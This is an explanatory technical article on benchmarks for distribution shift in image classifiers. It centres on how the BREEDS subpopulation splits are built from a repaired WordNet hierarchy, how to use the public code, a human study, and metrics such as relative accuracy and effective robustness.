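# Benchmarks that combine noise, adversarial perturbations and changes of subpopulation or domain

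## What these benchmarks test, and the kinds of shift they use

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "bear". Developers usually test it on pictures set aside from its training collection, so the score holds only for similar pictures. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets later. Some benchmarks create such a shift on purpose to measure how much it lowers the score. They leave some kinds of dog out of training, add noise to the test pictures, compute small changes to the pictures that make a particular model err, take test pictures from a new source, or combine several of these.

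Suppose every training picture labelled "dog" shows a poodle or a terrier, and the classifier is then shown a Dalmatian. This example comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), the best-known benchmark of this sort. The right answer is still "dog", although the model has never seen a dog with that coat. If the picture is also grainy because it was taken in poor light, both the breed and the image quality differ from training. If the classifier gets this picture wrong, one can't tell from the error alone which change caused it. To find out, one also has to test the classifier on clear pictures of Dalmatians and grainy pictures of poodles, which are much easier to get if one controls the test data.

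### Source, target and what differs between them

Each example consists of a picture $x$ and its label $y$. The source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ describes how often each pairing of picture and label occurs in the training data and in new samples of the same kind. The target distribution $p_t(x,y)$ describes the changed data used for testing. Both can be factored as $p(x,y)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, where $p(y)$ describes how common each label is and $p(x\mid y)$ describes what pictures with that label look like.

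The second factor splits again when a broad label, or superclass ("dog"), contains finer kinds, or subclasses ("poodle"). Writing $k$ for the subclass,

$$p(x\mid y)=\sum_k p(k\mid y)\,p(x\mid k).$$

In the example, the source has $p(\text{poodle}\mid\text{dog})=p(\text{terrier}\mid\text{dog})=\tfrac12$ and $p(\text{Dalmatian}\mid\text{dog})=0$. In the target, every dog is a Dalmatian. The distribution of pictures within each breed, $p(x\mid k)$, is the same in both. Grain instead changes the pictures of each breed and leaves the mix of breeds the same.

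| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | With dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | $p(x\mid k)$, through a program that adds noise, blur or fog | Labels and mix of subclasses | Grainy poodles |
| Adversarial perturbation | $x$, by a small amount computed against one model | Labels and mix of subclasses | A poodle whose pixels an attacker nudges until the model answers "cat" |
| Domain change | Where or how the data were collected, or their style | The labels | Drawings of poodles |
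| Subpopulation shift | $p(k\mid y)$ | $p(x\mid k)$ | Dalmatians instead of poodles |
| Changed label proportions | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | The same breeds, but far fewer dogs than cats |
| Spurious correlation | The link between $y$ and an irrelevant attribute | What the animal itself looks like | Dogs always on grass in training, anywhere in the test |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, since both alter pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, a set $C$ of corruptions and data drawn from $\mathcal D$, robustness to corruption is an average,

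$$\mathbb E_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

while robustness to adversarial perturbation is a minimum over all changes $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$,

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b}\ \mathbb P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

The average ranges over corruptions chosen independently of the classifier. The minimum depends on $f$, and in practice an attack computes a new $\delta$ for each picture and each model. Researchers can therefore save a corrupted test set and share the same files with everyone. An adversarial test produces different pictures for each model, so two models under attack are not, strictly, tested on the same target distribution.

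*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of shifts from real applications, represents domain change by treating all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or wildlife cameras. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, and training and test data are mixtures with different weights, $P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d$ and $P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$. If the test hospitals had zero weight in training, the problem is called domain generalization. A change of style fits the same formula. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons.

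Subpopulation shift has nearly the same mathematics, but papers define the term differently. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the source as $\sum_g\alpha_gP_g$ and the target as $\sum_g\beta_gP_g$, where each $g$ is a group within the data. In the mild case, every group appears in training and only the proportions change. In BREEDS, the target subclasses are absent from training, so $\alpha_g=0$. Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" only for the mild case, so under their definitions the Dalmatian problem would count as domain generalization. Yang and colleagues put one of the BREEDS tasks under "attribute generalization", and Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier called the same ability "subtype robustness". The wider sense is the useful one here, covering any change in the mix of subclasses within a superclass, with BREEDS at the extreme end. Whether a subclass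 is rare or absent still matters in practice, because a developer can give extra weight to a few Dalmatians in a training set but can't reweight a subclass that has no examples.

A spurious correlation links the label to something in the picture other than the object. Yang and colleagues separate the features that determine the label, $x_{\text{core}}$, from an attribute $a$ such as the background. The correlation is present when $p_{\text{train}}(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg p_{\text{train}}(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$ in the training data but not in the test data, so that in training the attribute accompanies the label far more often than the object's features would explain. If all the squares in training are red, all the ellipses yellow and all the hearts blue, a model can classify every shape by its colour, but it will then fail when the colours vary independently of shape.

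Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe such cases using one label $y$ and one other attribute $a$, where the label's frequency is $p(y)=\sum_a p(y\mid a)\,p(a)$. A spurious correlation changes $p(y\mid a)$, while a rare or missing attribute value changes $p(a)$. Any shift in these two variables changes one or both of these terms. Noise can also fit this scheme if "grainy" is treated as an attribute value missing from the training data. Adversarial perturbations fit it poorly because they depend on both the model and the data.

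### Why the cause has to be known

Two older statistical terms, covariate shift and label shift, classify shifts differently from the table. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$ that leaves $p(y\mid x)$ alone, and label shift as a change in $p(y)$ that leaves $p(x\mid y)$ alone. The table shows changed label proportions in their pure form, which is label shift, but real cases are seldom so pure. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, treatment protocols, the age of the infected and the genetic makeup of the virus changed along with the share of positive cases.

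In a BREEDS test, the target may include Dalmatians when the source has none. This looks like covariate shift, since a picture of a Dalmatian has the label "dog" wherever it appears. The standard correction for covariate shift weights each source picture by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which works only if the target contains nothing the source lacked. Because $p_s(x)$ is zero for a Dalmatian, the theory that makes covariate shift tractable gives no guarantee here, which is one reason people measure the loss by experiment.

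It is also impossible, in general, to tell from unlabelled test data what kind of shift has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Let $x$ be a single number, with one class forming a bell curve around $\mu_1$ and the other a bell curve around $\mu_2$. The two curves have weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ in the source, and $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ in the unlabelled target. The change could be label shift, where the classes have become more or less common, or covariate shift, where certain values of $x$ have become more common but the probability of each class at a given $x$ is unchanged. Both explanations fit the target data exactly, yet they imply different error rates for every classifier. Only labels or outside knowledge can settle which is right, and an author who made the shift has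 both.

### Synthetic shifts, constructed splits and natural shifts

The table sorts shifts by what changes. They can also be sorted by how the changed data was obtained, which matters at least as much in deciding how far to trust a result.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into synthetic and natural. A shift is synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness, and natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images. Corruptions and adversarial perturbations are synthetic, while ImageNetV2 is natural. ImageNetV2 is a new test set for ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, and was built by repeating the original collection process.

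BREEDS fits neither category comfortably. Its images are unmodified, but its shift did not arise on its own; an author decided which breeds to withhold. Koh and colleagues accordingly list data splits separately from image transformations, and set both apart from shifts found in real use. That gives three categories:

- A **synthetic shift** alters the inputs.
- A **constructed split** divides unaltered data between training and test so that the two differ in a chosen way.
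- A **natural shift** lies between datasets that people collected separately and left unaltered.

Some datasets don't fit neatly into one category. ImageNet-A consists of real, unedited web photographs, but only ones that a particular model had misclassified. Researchers often call a dataset "synthetic" because a computer drew its pictures, as with the coloured squares and hearts above, but choosing which of those drawings go into training is still a constructed split.

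BREEDS uses unaltered test images, with no added noise or adversarial perturbations. Santurkar and colleagues do use Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations in the BREEDS paper, but only during training, and they find that models trained this way handle new subclasses slightly better. Researchers who report results on noisy or attacked BREEDS images added the noise or attacks themselves.

The main advantage of building a shift is that its cause is known. Anyone who collects a second dataset also changes things they didn't intend to, such as the cameras, the websites and the labelling instructions. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), found that even matching a new dataset to an old one on a chosen measure can introduce statistical bias. When one dataset is split to create the shift, both parts come from the same collection process,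 so unintended differences in collection should mostly cancel. Corruptions can give even tighter control. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, corrupted the same images they had used for the clean measurement, so only image quality differed.

Benchmark designers can also adjust the strength of a built shift. They can apply noise at several severities, or make a split harder by choosing broader superclasses, whose subclasses resemble each other less. They can't set the strength of a natural shift, and some natural shifts have little effect on performance. Koh and colleagues examined object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and left it out of their benchmark because performance did not drop appreciably. Building a shift also takes little work. BREEDS reuses ImageNet's existing labels as its subclass labels, so it needed no new photographs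 and no new image annotation.

Constructed shifts are less realistic than natural ones. BREEDS assigns subclasses to training or test at random, whereas the gaps in a real training set probably follow a pattern, with rare, remote or recent things missing most often. The problem it models does occur in practice. Su and colleagues give the example of a species classifier for biodiversity monitoring that keeps encountering newly catalogued species from families in its training data. But the drop in performance on a random split of ImageNet may not match the drop in the field. Synthetic shifts, such as computer-generated fog, are even less realistic. Experiments are needed to establish how well results on constructed shifts predict results on natural ones.

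### From single shifts to combined ones

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested image corruption and subpopulation shift in the same paper, but did not combine them. The paper is known for ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. The subpopulation test, which attracted much less notice, is in an appendix titled "A separate type of robustness". For it, they picked 25 broad types, such as bird, vehicle and fungus, from the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes. A subtype counted as "seen" if it was also among the 1,000 classes on which standard models train, and as "unseen" otherwise. They refitted only the last layer of trained models to predict the broad type, and found that accuracy was noticeably lower on unseen subtypes. Newer architectures followed nearly the same trend as the others. Su and colleagues trace this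 line of work back to that appendix and describe the setting as largely under-explored since.

BREEDS (2020) controlled the comparison between seen and unseen subtypes more carefully. In the 2019 test, the seen subtypes were those selected for the 1,000-class list, so they might have differed from the unseen ones in other respects. Santurkar and colleagues took both the seen (source) and unseen subclasses from the 1,000 classes, split them at random, and trained their models from scratch on the source subclasses alone.

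Tests that combine image corruption with new subclasses appeared in 2022. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to predict a model's accuracy without labels, and needed a wide range of shifts on which to try their method. They used the BREEDS tasks to test both familiar and new subclasses under ImageNet-C corruptions and under natural shifts such as ImageNetV2. In 2023, *RLSbench* combined BREEDS subclasses with ImageNetV2 images and also varied the label proportions. In *OODRobustBench*, also from 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on images that already differed from the training data because they were corrupted or came from a new source. They noted that research on attacks and research on shifted data had mostly been separate until then.

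In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used datasets with several labelled attributes to create spurious correlations, rare values and unseen values, singly and in every combination. They criticized most earlier benchmarks for testing one shift at a time. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reuses the 2022 design, applying corruptions and natural shifts to familiar and new BREEDS subclasses. It wrongly expands the name as "Benchmark for Robustness under Evolving Distribution Shifts"; the name refers to breeds of dog. None of these combined designs includes an adversarial attack on pictures of held-out subclasses.

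## Building a subpopulation split from a class hierarchy

Holding some breeds of dog out of training requires knowing which breed each picture shows. ImageNet's labels already separate bloodhounds from Pekinese, so Santurkar and colleagues only had to add broader labels, such as "dog", above them. The model has to predict only the broader label, and the original labels are used to put some breeds in the training set and others in the test set.

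### The procedure

1. Take a labelled dataset and a hierarchy whose lowest nodes, or leaves, are the dataset's classes.
2. Repair the hierarchy by hand, so that each node groups things that look alike and nodes at the same depth are about equally specific.
3. Choose a depth and, if wanted, a single branch such as "living thing". Every node at that depth in the branch is a candidate superclass.
4. Collect the dataset classes under each candidate, and drop any candidate with fewer than $N$ of them.
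5. Draw $N$ subclasses at random from each remaining superclass, so that all superclasses are the same size.
6. Assign half of each draw at random to the source and the other half to the target.
7. Train a model on the source pictures using only the superclass labels, then test it on new source pictures and on target pictures.

Everything after the repair runs automatically. In the earlier notation, $p_s(k\mid y)$ is about $2/N$ for each source subclass and zero for each target subclass, and $p_t(k\mid y)$ is the reverse. The value $2/N$ is approximate because ImageNet's classes differ slightly in size. The source and target have the same superclasses.

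Because the subclasses are split at random, Santurkar and colleagues expect the source and target halves to be about equally hard. A low target score should therefore come from unfamiliar subclasses rather than harder images. They also trained reference models directly on the target subclasses, which shows what accuracy is possible there.

One can train the network on the superclass labels directly, or train it to tell the source subclasses apart and then fit a new last layer for the superclasses. Su and colleagues tried both on Living-17, one of the BREEDS tasks, and found almost no difference. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, lost 32.4 points of accuracy on unseen subclasses with direct training and 31.6 with the two-stage method. Training from scratch matters more, since a network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already been trained on the target subclasses.

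### Repairing WordNet

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings from general to specific. This hierarchy groups classes by meaning rather than by appearance, which is all a classifier can use. Santurkar and colleagues describe three problems with using it to build subpopulation splits, and illustrate them with superclasses that Huh, Agrawal and Efros made in 2016 by clustering WordNet automatically.

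Many WordNet groupings are abstract, often based on what things are for, so an umbrella and a roof are both "coverings". The automatic "covering" superclass also contains window shades, pajamas and football helmets, and there is no reason to expect a model that has learned pajamas to put a window shade in the same group. Santurkar and colleagues deleted nodes like this and attached their children to other parents.

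The hierarchy is also much more detailed in some places than in others. The part under "dog" is 25 times larger than the part under "cat", so a node's depth isn't a reliable measure of how specific it is. The automatic grouping puts "organism", which covers the whole animal kingdom, at the same level as "produce". Holding out half the organisms is a far bigger change than holding out half the fruit and vegetables, and a score averaged over both would be hard to interpret. Santurkar and colleagues removed nodes where WordNet was too detailed, joining each node's parents directly to its children. They also inserted a dummy parent above any node that sat too high, to lower it a level. After these changes, "dog" was at the same depth as "cat" and "flower".

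A WordNet node can have several parents, so one class can fall under two superclasses. The automatic "covering" and "commodity" groups share 49 ImageNet classes, including the bow tie, and either answer would be correct for an image of a bow tie. A shared class could also end up in the source of one superclass and the target of another. The deletions and reattachments fixed this without a separate step, because they left every node with a single parent. Santurkar and colleagues also removed some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere.

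All this depends on judgement, and the finished tasks keep some of WordNet's logic. In Entity-30, a model learns "fruit" from pictures of strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, then is tested on buckeyes, acorns and corn. The grouping is botanically fair, but the test pictures look very different from the training ones. "Footwear" in the same task includes the maillot (a swimsuit or a dancer's tights) in training and the knee pad in the test. Non-living-26 classes a parking meter as a timepiece. A model's errors on such examples may be partly due to the labels.

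Santurkar and colleagues found that models did about equally well on all superclasses in the source, so the repair seems to have evened out the superclasses as long as the subclasses are familiar. On the target, the drop in performance varied widely between superclasses. They suggest that some superclasses may still be broader than others, or that models may be more sensitive to new subclasses in some categories, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

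### The four ImageNet tasks

Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Each task is named after its branch of the class hierarchy and its number of superclasses, where "entity" is the root of the hierarchy.

| Task | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | ImageNet classes used | Source / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3 | 13, such as mammal and furniture | 20 | 260 | 130 / 130 |
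| Entity-30 | 4 | 30, such as carnivore and fruit | 8 | 240 | 120 / 120 |
| Living-17 | 5 | 17, such as bear and ape | 4 | 68 | 34 / 34 |
| Non-living-26 | 5 | 26, such as fence and ball | 4 | 104 | 52 / 52 |

Living-17 is the easiest to follow in full. The living branch yields 17 superclasses at depth 5, all of them animals. Each has four subclasses, two for training and two for the test. The poodles and Dalmatians of the usual illustration don't appear in it. These are five of the superclasses:

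| Superclass | Training subclasses | Test subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Fox | Grey fox, Arctic fox | Red fox, kit fox |
| Wolf | Coyote, red wolf | White wolf, timber wolf |
| Bear | Sloth bear, American black bear | Polar bear, brown bear |
| Ape | Gibbon, orangutan | Gorilla, chimpanzee |

Among the training dogs, foxes, wolves and bears in these rows, only the Arctic fox usually has a white coat. The test set includes the white wolf, the Great Pyrenees and the polar bear. A model that had learned to associate white fur with foxes could get all three wrong while doing well on new pictures from the source. This difference between training and test arose by chance in the random draw.

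BREEDS keeps ImageNet's division into training and validation pictures. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training pictures and 50 validation pictures per class, so the source side of Living-17 has about $34\times1{,}300=44{,}200$ pictures for training and $34\times50=1{,}700$ for testing. The target side also has 1,700 test pictures. Su and colleagues list 39,780 training pictures because they set aside a tenth of the source training pictures for choosing between versions of a model. They used only source pictures for this so that target pictures could not influence the choice. The target's own training pictures stay unused unless someone retrains part of the model or trains a reference model on them.

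With 1,700 test pictures, the 95% margin of error on target accuracy is a little over two percentage points. For a single superclass, which has only 100 target pictures, it can reach about ten. These margins account for the choice of pictures but not the choice of subclasses. Each superclass's four subclasses can be divided into a training pair and a target pair in six ways, which gives $6^{17}$, or about 17 trillion, possible versions of Living-17. A version with the Great Pyrenees in training might well give a different score. Su and colleagues repeated their training with a second random seed, but this changed only the starting weights, not the division into seen and unseen subclasses.

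Keeping the published split makes new results directly comparable with old ones, which is a large benefit. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trains a new type of classifier from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30 and compares it with accuracies taken from the original BREEDS paper. Anyone who creates a new split has to retrain the older models to make the same comparison.

### Making the split easier or harder

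Depth is the most obvious setting because nodes nearer the root give broader superclasses, which Santurkar and colleagues expect to be harder. The four published tasks are a poor test of this because other things change along with depth. Entity-13 has the broadest superclasses, yet a ResNet-50 keeps 68% of its source accuracy there, compared with 47% on Non-living-26. But the model trains on ten subclasses per superclass in Entity-13 and two in Non-living-26, and Entity-13 has 13 superclasses instead of 26. Measuring the effect of depth alone would require holding the numbers of subclasses and superclasses fixed.

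The number of training subclasses matters by itself. Su and colleagues varied it from one to four per superclass in a task with 25 superclasses, keeping the number of training pictures per superclass constant. Accuracy on unseen subclasses was 26.1% with one training subclass, 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. Accuracy on the training subclasses rose much less, from 79.8% to 85.8%. So a model trained on a fixed number of dog pictures recognizes unseen breeds better if the pictures cover more breeds, though most of the gain came by the third. A benchmark builder can therefore make the test harder by using fewer training subclasses, without changing the hierarchy.

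One can also choose which subclasses to separate. The published tasks do this at random, but in an appendix Santurkar and colleagues compare random splits with "good" and "bad" ones. In a good, or benign, split the source and target subclasses share a parent in the hierarchy. In a bad, or adversarial, split they are as far apart in the hierarchy as the superclass allows. For "mammal", a benign split would put some dogs on each side, while an adversarial one might put all the dogs in training and all the hoofed animals in the test. ("Adversarial" describes the choice of subclasses here; nobody alters the pictures.)

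This comparison used Entity-13 and Entity-30. Source accuracy was about the same for all three kinds of split, but target accuracy differed a lot and was lowest for the adversarial split. Retraining only the model's last layer on target images largely removed the differences. This suggests that the networks had learned features that were useful for the distant subclasses too, and that much of the extra loss came from how the last layer combined them. Because target accuracy varies with the kind of split, two BREEDS scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind, even when the superclasses are identical.

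The same hierarchy can also produce the mild form of subpopulation shift, where only the proportions change, as Santurkar and colleagues mention in a footnote. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does something similar with the BREEDS hierarchy to test a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single label. The groups are nodes at depth 3, with 26 groups of three ImageNet classes in one experiment and 15 groups of 17 in another. A single parameter sets how unequal the groups' frequencies are. As it goes to infinity, the frequencies become equal and the shift vanishes, so the shift can be increased continuously from zero, which isn't possible with a strict BREEDS split. But the models in these experiments had trained on ImageNet, so the results are about unusual mixtures of familiar classes.

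### Using the public code

The BREEDS code is part of robustness, a Python library from Mądry's group. Its walkthrough, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, covers both the published tasks and custom ones. The user needs a copy of ImageNet in one folder (`data_dir`) and the repaired hierarchy in another (`info_dir`). Living-17 then takes a few lines:

```python
from robustness import datasets
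from robustness.tools.breeds_helpers import setup_breeds, make_living17

setup_breeds(info_dir)   # fetches the repaired hierarchy
superclasses, split, names = make_living17(info_dir, split="rand")
source_ids, target_ids = split

source = datasets.CustomImageNet(data_dir, source_ids)
target = datasets.CustomImageNet(data_dir, target_ids)

source_train, source_test = source.make_loaders(workers, batch_size)
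target_train, target_test = target.make_loaders(workers, batch_size)
```

The model trains on `source_train`. Its accuracy on `source_test` and `target_test` gives the two numbers to compare.

For a custom task, `BreedsDatasetGenerator` has the function `get_superclasses`, whose arguments match the choices described above. `level` is the depth, `ancestor` restricts the task to one branch, and `Nsubclasses` sets how many subclasses each superclass must have, which by default is the size of the smallest superclass. `balanced` makes all superclasses the same size, and `split` takes `"rand"`, `"good"` or `"bad"`. With `split=None`, the function returns all the subclasses in the first list, which is convenient for training a comparison model on all of them.

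The published material contains two errors that affect anyone who copies it. In the robustness walkthrough, the line that prepares the target pictures calls `dataset_source.make_loaders`, but evidently should call `dataset_target.make_loaders`. As written, it loads source pictures as the target, so the model appears to lose no accuracy. The paper's pseudocode has a smaller error. It assigns subclass $i$ to the source when $i\le N/2$, which gives equal halves only if counting starts at one. Python's `enumerate` starts at zero by default, so a literal translation with $N=4$ would put three subclasses in the source and one in the target. The library's `print_dataset_info` function lists the subclasses on each side, which makes it quick to check them against the lists in the paper.

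### The human study

A low target score is weak evidence about a model if the target pictures don't belong with the source pictures. Santurkar and colleagues therefore recruited people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and tested them on all four tasks.

Each annotator saw two groups of 20 source pictures, each group from a different superclass. The groups had no names, so the annotator had to work out what the pictures in each had in common. The annotator then sorted 12 new pictures between the two groups. In the main condition the new pictures came from the target subclasses, and in a control condition they came from the source. Each superclass was paired with three others chosen at random, and three people did each pairing, for 15 cents apiece. For Living-17 that comes to $17\times3\times3=153$ jobs per condition, or 1,836 sorted pictures.

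Human annotators did well on new source pictures and only slightly worse on target pictures. When the best network in the paper, a DenseNet-121, was tested on pairs of superclasses in the same way, it beat the annotators on the source but did worse than they did on the target. So the target pictures contain enough information for the task, and impossible labels alone can't explain a model's large drop in performance.

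The study also compared the BREEDS superclasses with the automatic WordNet ones, and annotators did better on BREEDS in every task, even without any shift. Santurkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the repair worked. I expect they are partly right, but the two sets differ in the number of superclasses as well as in their quality.

The nearest automatic clustering to Entity-13 had 36 groups, and the nearest to Entity-30 had 127. Finer groups tend to be more alike, which could make them harder to tell apart however well they were built.

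Choosing between two groups is also much easier than choosing between 17. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and most random pairs, such as crab and bear, are easy to tell apart. The hard cases in Living-17 are similar animals such as dog, wolf and fox. With three partners drawn at random for "dog" from the other 16 superclasses, the chance that wolf or fox was among them was 35%. People might lose more accuracy on the full 17-way task, but the study reports no figure for that.

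Hiding the names also didn't remove what the annotators already knew. Someone shown 20 pictures of bloodhounds and Pekinese recognizes them as dogs, and has probably seen a papillon before. The model's training data includes only those two breeds of dog, though it has about 2,600 pictures of them. The study therefore supports the claim that the labels make visual sense to people with ordinary experience, but it can't show that a person who had seen only two breeds would recognize a third.

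### Other sources of subclass labels

The method needs only a sensible grouping of classes, which other datasets also have. CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images, has 20 superclasses of five classes each. Su and colleagues trained on three classes from each superclass and tested on the other two, mainly as a quick check. Where no hierarchy exists, researchers can group the classes by hand, and the work grows with the number of classes, not the number of images.

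The full ImageNet collection offers far more unseen subclasses than BREEDS, although Santurkar and colleagues described the extra classes in 2021 as no longer publicly available. Su and colleagues used it to rebuild the 2019 test by Hendrycks and Dietterich, with 383 seen subclasses and 3,872 unseen ones under the same 25 broad types. The seen subclasses are very unevenly spread, with 117 for "dog" and one for "fungus". This helps in studying how variety in training affects the result, but it makes an overall average hard to interpret. Accuracy on dogs fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on unseen breeds, while accuracy on big cats, with three seen subclasses, fell from 96.0% to 5.3%. Many of the big cats may have been classified as "cat", which is a separate label in the same task.

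Biological taxonomy provides a ready-made class hierarchy. The 2021 version of iNaturalist contains wildlife photographs labelled with 10,000 species. Su and colleagues used 25 orders as superclasses, each with more than 100 species, and divided the species evenly into 3,427 seen in training and 3,427 unseen. With 50 training pictures per seen species, the training set has about 171,000 pictures, and the seen and unseen test sets have about 34,000 each. The taxonomy also provides a natural scale of difficulty, because an unseen species may share a genus with a training species, or only a family, or only the order.

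The drop on unseen species was 7 to 13 points, compared with 29 to 40 on the other datasets, probably because each order has so many species in training that an unseen one usually has a close relative among them. But taxonomy groups species by descent, and relatives don't always look alike, so the "abstract grouping" problem can come back in another form.

Benchmark builders can also split data by attributes other than the kind of object. Santurkar and colleagues suggest the brand in product reviews, the location in driving footage, or facial attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. But many benchmarks with attribute labels use them differently. *ODP-Bench* (2025) includes CelebA, the chest X-ray set CheXpert, and Waterbirds, which pairs land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. For each, the target is the subgroup on which earlier research found that models did worst.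 SubpopBench, which Yang and colleagues released with *Change is Hard*, also puts attribute-labelled datasets beside a BREEDS task. In datasets like Waterbirds, the difficult subgroup is usually present but rare in the training data, so a low score on it often reflects a model's reliance on a spurious correlation more than its difficulty with a new kind of object.

Splits based on context labels are closer to the BREEDS design. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) starts from Visual Genome, a set of over 100,000 pictures with labels for all the objects in each one. It divides each of 410 classes into an average of about 31 subsets according to what else is in the picture, so cats with keyboards and cats with sinks are separate subsets. A graph records how similar the subsets are, and the distance between two of them measures the size of the shift. This distance has the same purpose as the benign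 and adversarial splits in BREEDS, but it is finer-grained and doesn't depend on a hierarchy of words.

*A^2* (2026), a paper about how vision models locate objects, uses MetaShift to build a BREEDS-like test with eight animals. It divides each animal's contexts equally between training and test, with no overlap. Elephants, for example, appear with people, ropes, walls and trees in training, and with water, umbrellas, cameras and dirt in the test. But one photograph can contain both a tree and an umbrella. Pictures that belonged to both sides were removed from the training set, which made it far smaller than the test set. BREEDS doesn't have this overlap because each ImageNet picture has a single class label.

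Label quality is a more serious concern. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out MetaShift because a manual check found many wrong labels. Some pictures lacked the animal, the context object or both. The check covered only cats and dogs, so the other classes may be better. But on a split like this, an error caused by a wrong test label counts as a failure to generalize, so a builder should check a sample of each subset before attributing errors to the model.

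## Scoring a model on unseen subpopulations

A BREEDS test measures each model's accuracy on new source pictures and on target pictures. Researchers combine these two numbers in several ways, and the method can change which of two models ranks higher. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A gets 80% of the source pictures and 75% of the target pictures right, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the target pictures, but its accuracy drops 14 points from source to target, compared with five for A.

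### Target accuracy, drop and relative accuracy

Target accuracy is the right measure for choosing a model for data like the target, and by that measure B is better. But it reflects general ability as well as robustness, because a network that is more accurate on familiar subclasses is usually more accurate on new ones too.

The drop in points, source accuracy minus target accuracy, partly corrects for this, but it favours models with low source accuracy. Random guessing among the 17 superclasses of Living-17 is right about 6% of the time on both source and target, so it has no drop. When Su and colleagues trained five networks from scratch on Non-living-26, the one with the smallest drop, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, was also the least accurate on the target. Its accuracy fell 32.9 points to 30.3%, while a ResNet-18's fell 37.6 points to 46.5%.

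Relative accuracy is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues use it to compare training methods because a new method can change source accuracy as well as target accuracy. Model A keeps 94% of its source accuracy and model B keeps 84%. On Non-living-26, the ResNet-18 has a higher relative accuracy than the transformer, at 55% to 48%.

A random guesser still gets a perfect ratio, though, and a weak model can get a higher ratio than a strong one. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared ImageNet classifiers on a range of shifts. One model had 36% accuracy on ImageNet and kept 72% of that on natural shifts, while another had 85% and kept 66%. The first has the better ratio, but its accuracy on the shifted data is roughly 26%, against 56% for the second. Feuer and colleagues therefore call a model robust only if it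 has at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that under shift. The networks trained from scratch on BREEDS keep at most 70% of their accuracy.

### Effective robustness

Comparing drops makes sense if equally robust models all lose the same number of points, and comparing ratios makes sense if they all lose the same share. Taori and colleagues measure the relationship instead of assuming one. They take ordinary models, trained without any special attention to robustness, and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above this curve:

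$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is source accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is target accuracy. An ordinary model should have $\rho$ near zero.

They fit the curve as a straight line on the logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=a\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b.$$

This scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as going from 50% to 68%, since both multiply the odds of a right answer by about 2.1. The line, based on 78 ordinary ImageNet networks, fitted their data well, but they warn that other shifts may follow a different trend.

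For the two imaginary models, $\rho(A)-\rho(B)=\beta(90\%)-\beta(80\%)-1$ point. So A is more robust unless ordinary models gain one point or less on the target when their source accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

Su and colleagues' results on Living-17 show what difference the baseline makes. The table lists their five networks from least to most accurate on the source, with drops calculated before rounding.

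| Network | Source (%) | Target (%) | Drop (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 53% |
| AlexNet | 86.8 | 53.8 | 33.0 | 62% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 64% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.4 | 57.3 | 32.1 | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 68% |

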